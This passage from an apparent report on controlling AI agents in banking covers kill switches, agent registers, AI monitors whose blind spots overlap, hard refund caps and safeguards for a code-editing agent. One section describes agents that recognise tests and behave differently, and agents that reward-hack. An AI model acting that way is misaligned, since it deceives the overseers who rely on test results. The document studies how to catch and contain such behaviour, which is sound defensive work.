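How the software stops also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market with 400 AI agents. Hard limits, combined with a fast way to react to shocks, removed the crashes that the agents had caused or amplified. The study recommends that once many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should halt instead of selling its position. If hundreds of agents sold at once, they could push the price down further and breach more limits.

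Stopping an office agent creates a queue of work. If the bank's agent that takes 50,000 actions a day stops for six hours, 12,500 actions accumulate. At two minutes each, clearing them by hand takes 417 hours, or about a day's work for 60 staff. IBM Promontory warns that organisations may lose the ability to do the work by hand as fewer people do it. Gong and colleagues therefore want a documented manual route, with its own approvals and records, in place before an outage.

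Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to stop safely. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new database, and someone halts it halfway. If it deletes each old record after copying it, half the customers are now missing from each system. The bank needs one control that lets the agent finish its current step and then stop, and another that cuts off its access at once. The bank can make both safer by having the agent keep the old records until it has copied and checked everything. The second line can test both controls by halting a copy of the system at random moments and seeing what still works.

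Banks may not be ready to shut down a malfunctioning AI system. The software vendor CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* cites a June 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, in which 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. Because this category combines two subjects, and "least prepared" does not mean unable, the survey does not support CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks are not confident they could shut down such a system. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that examiners have begun to ask about kill switches in routine examinations.

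### Running the version that people tested

Validation assumes that a model stays the same between reviews unless somebody records a change. That was mostly true of banks' older lending models, but not of Knight's router.

Much more can change in an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent's risk shifts with its underlying model, tools, login permissions and surroundings. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that the supplier can replace the model without anyone at the bank initiating the change. Fully validating the agent after every such change would be as impractical as fully validating a model that retrains every week.

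Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate much of this work. Software would record the model's version, the agent's list of tools and a fingerprint of its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The bank's register of agents would also control whether each agent may run. If the supplier released a new version, the agent's status would change automatically, so it couldn't keep running under an old approval.

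The register can also block agents that depend on a faulty one. In a simulation with 17 agents, when one failed, the six that relied on it directly or indirectly were blocked, and the other ten kept running. But an automatic block's reliability depends on the alarm that triggers it. In the same study, a common way of setting the alarm for changes in reasoning raised a mild warning about roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents that were behaving normally. A better method removed these false warnings. The second line should therefore test the alarm before allowing it to block agents automatically.

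A fingerprint also covers only what the bank can see, so it stays the same if the supplier alters a model but keeps its version name. The contract can require the supplier to give advance notice of changes, as IBM Promontory recommends, and the bank can repeat a fixed set of test cases every day to check for unreported ones.

### A monitor with different weaknesses

A position limit compares two numbers, so it is unlikely to repeat a trading strategy's mistake. Financial firms have not always kept their checks this separate from the strategies they check, as Citigroup's disabled control showed in 2021.

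Some proposals use more AI to oversee agents. IBM Promontory recommends AI "watchdogs" that monitor for unusual behaviour. Hsu describes a company where no humans write or review code, and agents check one another's work at every step. He thinks this can be stronger than human approval if the company does it right, though the computing is expensive. He is right that agents can check more of the work, since people rarely manage to read every action.

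But more checks help little if every checker has the same blind spot. Suppose that no copy of a model can recognise 5% of harmful actions, and that each copy independently misses 10% of the rest. One check misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

of all harmful actions. Two checks miss about 6% and three miss 5.1%. However many copies the company adds, at least 5% of the harmful actions get through.

If the checker runs on a different supplier's model from the agent's, the second line can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by testing both on 200 known harmful actions and counting those that both miss. For payments, a simple program without AI is a better checker, because its errors have little to do with the agent's. No simple program can replace the AI checker for tasks that require judgement, such as deciding whether a letter misleads a customer, and people have to check some of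 the letters it passed.

### Behaving the same when watched

Ordinary trading software does not change its behaviour because someone is testing it. If Knight had sent a test order through the eighth server, it would have seen the same fault as on the day of the accident. But a language model can sometimes tell from the wording of a task that it is a test. An agent may also learn to earn a good score without doing what the testers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In either case, good results before launch may be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in use.

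Defenders of the financial controls can fairly reply that human traders also behave differently when they think compliance staff are watching, and that some, such as spoofers, deliberately disguise what they are doing. Finance has faced this problem for decades and has developed surveillance, independent records and investigations to deal with it. American Banker's *Compliance is banking's superpower* notes that banks used software to scan large amounts of text for signs of insider trading and money laundering well before ChatGPT.

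The reply shows that these controls do not depend on the subject being honest, but it does not show the same for validation. Banks rely heavily on tests before launch to approve a model, whereas no bank relies on an interview to establish that a trader will stay honest for ten years. If an agent can recognise a test, the second line has to treat it more like a trader and give more weight to what it does after launch.

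Some of the controls on traders also lose force. The prospect of a fine, dismissal or prison deters many people, but there is little reason to expect it to deter an agent. A thousand copies of an agent may also share the same bad habit, whereas traders differ from one another. An agent has no private phone, though, and a bank can record everything it does through the bank's systems. The bank can also run the agent through the same case twice, which it can't do with a trader. If the agent follows the rules when the customer is "Test User 7" but breaks them when the name looks real, its behavior in tests may not predict how it will treat real customers.

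The second line can also compare results before and after launch. Suppose an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 tests. If live cases are like the tests, its true violation rate is very probably below 0.3%. If a reviewer then finds eight violations in 1,000 live cases, chance is a poor explanation, since even a true rate of 0.3% would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. Either the agent behaves differently in tests or the tests do not resemble the work, and the second line should restrict the agent in both cases.

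### A refund agent with a cap

Suppose a shop's agent can pay refunds of $200, ten times a minute. One evening a fault makes it pay everyone who asks. If the second line needs 30 minutes to notice and react, the shop could lose

10 × $200 × 30 = $60,000.

Now suppose the payment system, which the agent cannot alter, allows no more than $5,000 of refunds in any rolling hour. The agent reaches the cap after 25 refunds, which takes two and a half minutes. The payment system rejects the rest, so the loss is still $5,000 when the second line reacts.

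It matters that the hourly cap is rolling, because if it reset at ten o'clock, the agent could pay out $5,000 just before ten and another $5,000 just after. Even a rolling cap only slows the loss if nobody responds. The agent could still pay out $5,000 an hour, or $40,000 over eight hours at night. Reaching the cap should therefore suspend all refunds until a person outside the business allows them again.

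The second line also has to choose the size of the cap. If honest refunds come to $3,000 in the busiest hour, an hourly cap of $5,000 will seldom inconvenience anyone. But a thief could still take ten $150 refunds an hour, or $36,000 a day, without reaching it. A limit for each customer or a program that looks for repeated claims would make this harder.

The cap is effective because harm from refunds adds up in dollars and the payment system can recognise every refund. When those two conditions hold, the others matter much less. The cap still works if the supplier replaced the model overnight, if the monitor has the same blind spots as the agent, or if the agent behaved well only in tests. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on trading agents, also recommends placing such limits outside the model's reasoning, but reports that published studies rarely describe them in enough detail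 to reproduce.

### An agent that edits production software

Suppose instead that a bank's agent edits the software behind its mobile app, which two million customers use. The bank cannot write an equivalent cap. A limit of 100 changed lines a day would delay useful work but still allow a one-line change that removes the password check. The damage could range from a confusing button to the loss of every customer's data, and the bank can't predict it from the size of the edit.

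Several controls remain, but none puts a ceiling on the loss.

| Control | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent edits a copy and cannot release its own changes, read customer data or alter the tests | Somebody else releases a harmful change |
| Tests that other people wrote | They catch known kinds of fault automatically | Nobody thought to test for the fault |
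| Human review of a few serious changes | A specialist reads any change to logins, payments or the deletion of data | The harm is in a change that looked routine |
| Gradual release | Few customers receive the change at first | The fault is rare or invisible |
| Return to the previous version | The fault does not last long | Criminals have already copied the data |

Gradual release comes closest to a cap, because it limits how many people a fault can affect at first. If the bank gives a change to 1% of customers for a day, 20,000 people receive it. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 will show up about 20 times, and the bank can withdraw the change before the fault affects the 2,000 customers it would in a full release. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about an 18% chance of appearing on the first day. Gradual release can also miss a security hole, which may affect nobody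 until a criminal finds it.

The bank thus has to depend more on validation, monitoring and human judgement, the controls that agents weaken most. The second line can still decide which parts of the software need a specialist's review, how large the first group of customers should be, and who may release a change. It can also check that the agent's permissions match what the developers have described. This partly answers Hsu's question about coding platforms. The engineers who use the agent are the first line, and the people who set the conditions for release can be the second if they do not report to the head of engineering.

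Unlike with refunds, the second line can't tell the board the most that the agent could lose in an hour. It may reasonably decide that the agent can propose changes to the password check or the payment code but never release them, even if every test so far has gone well.
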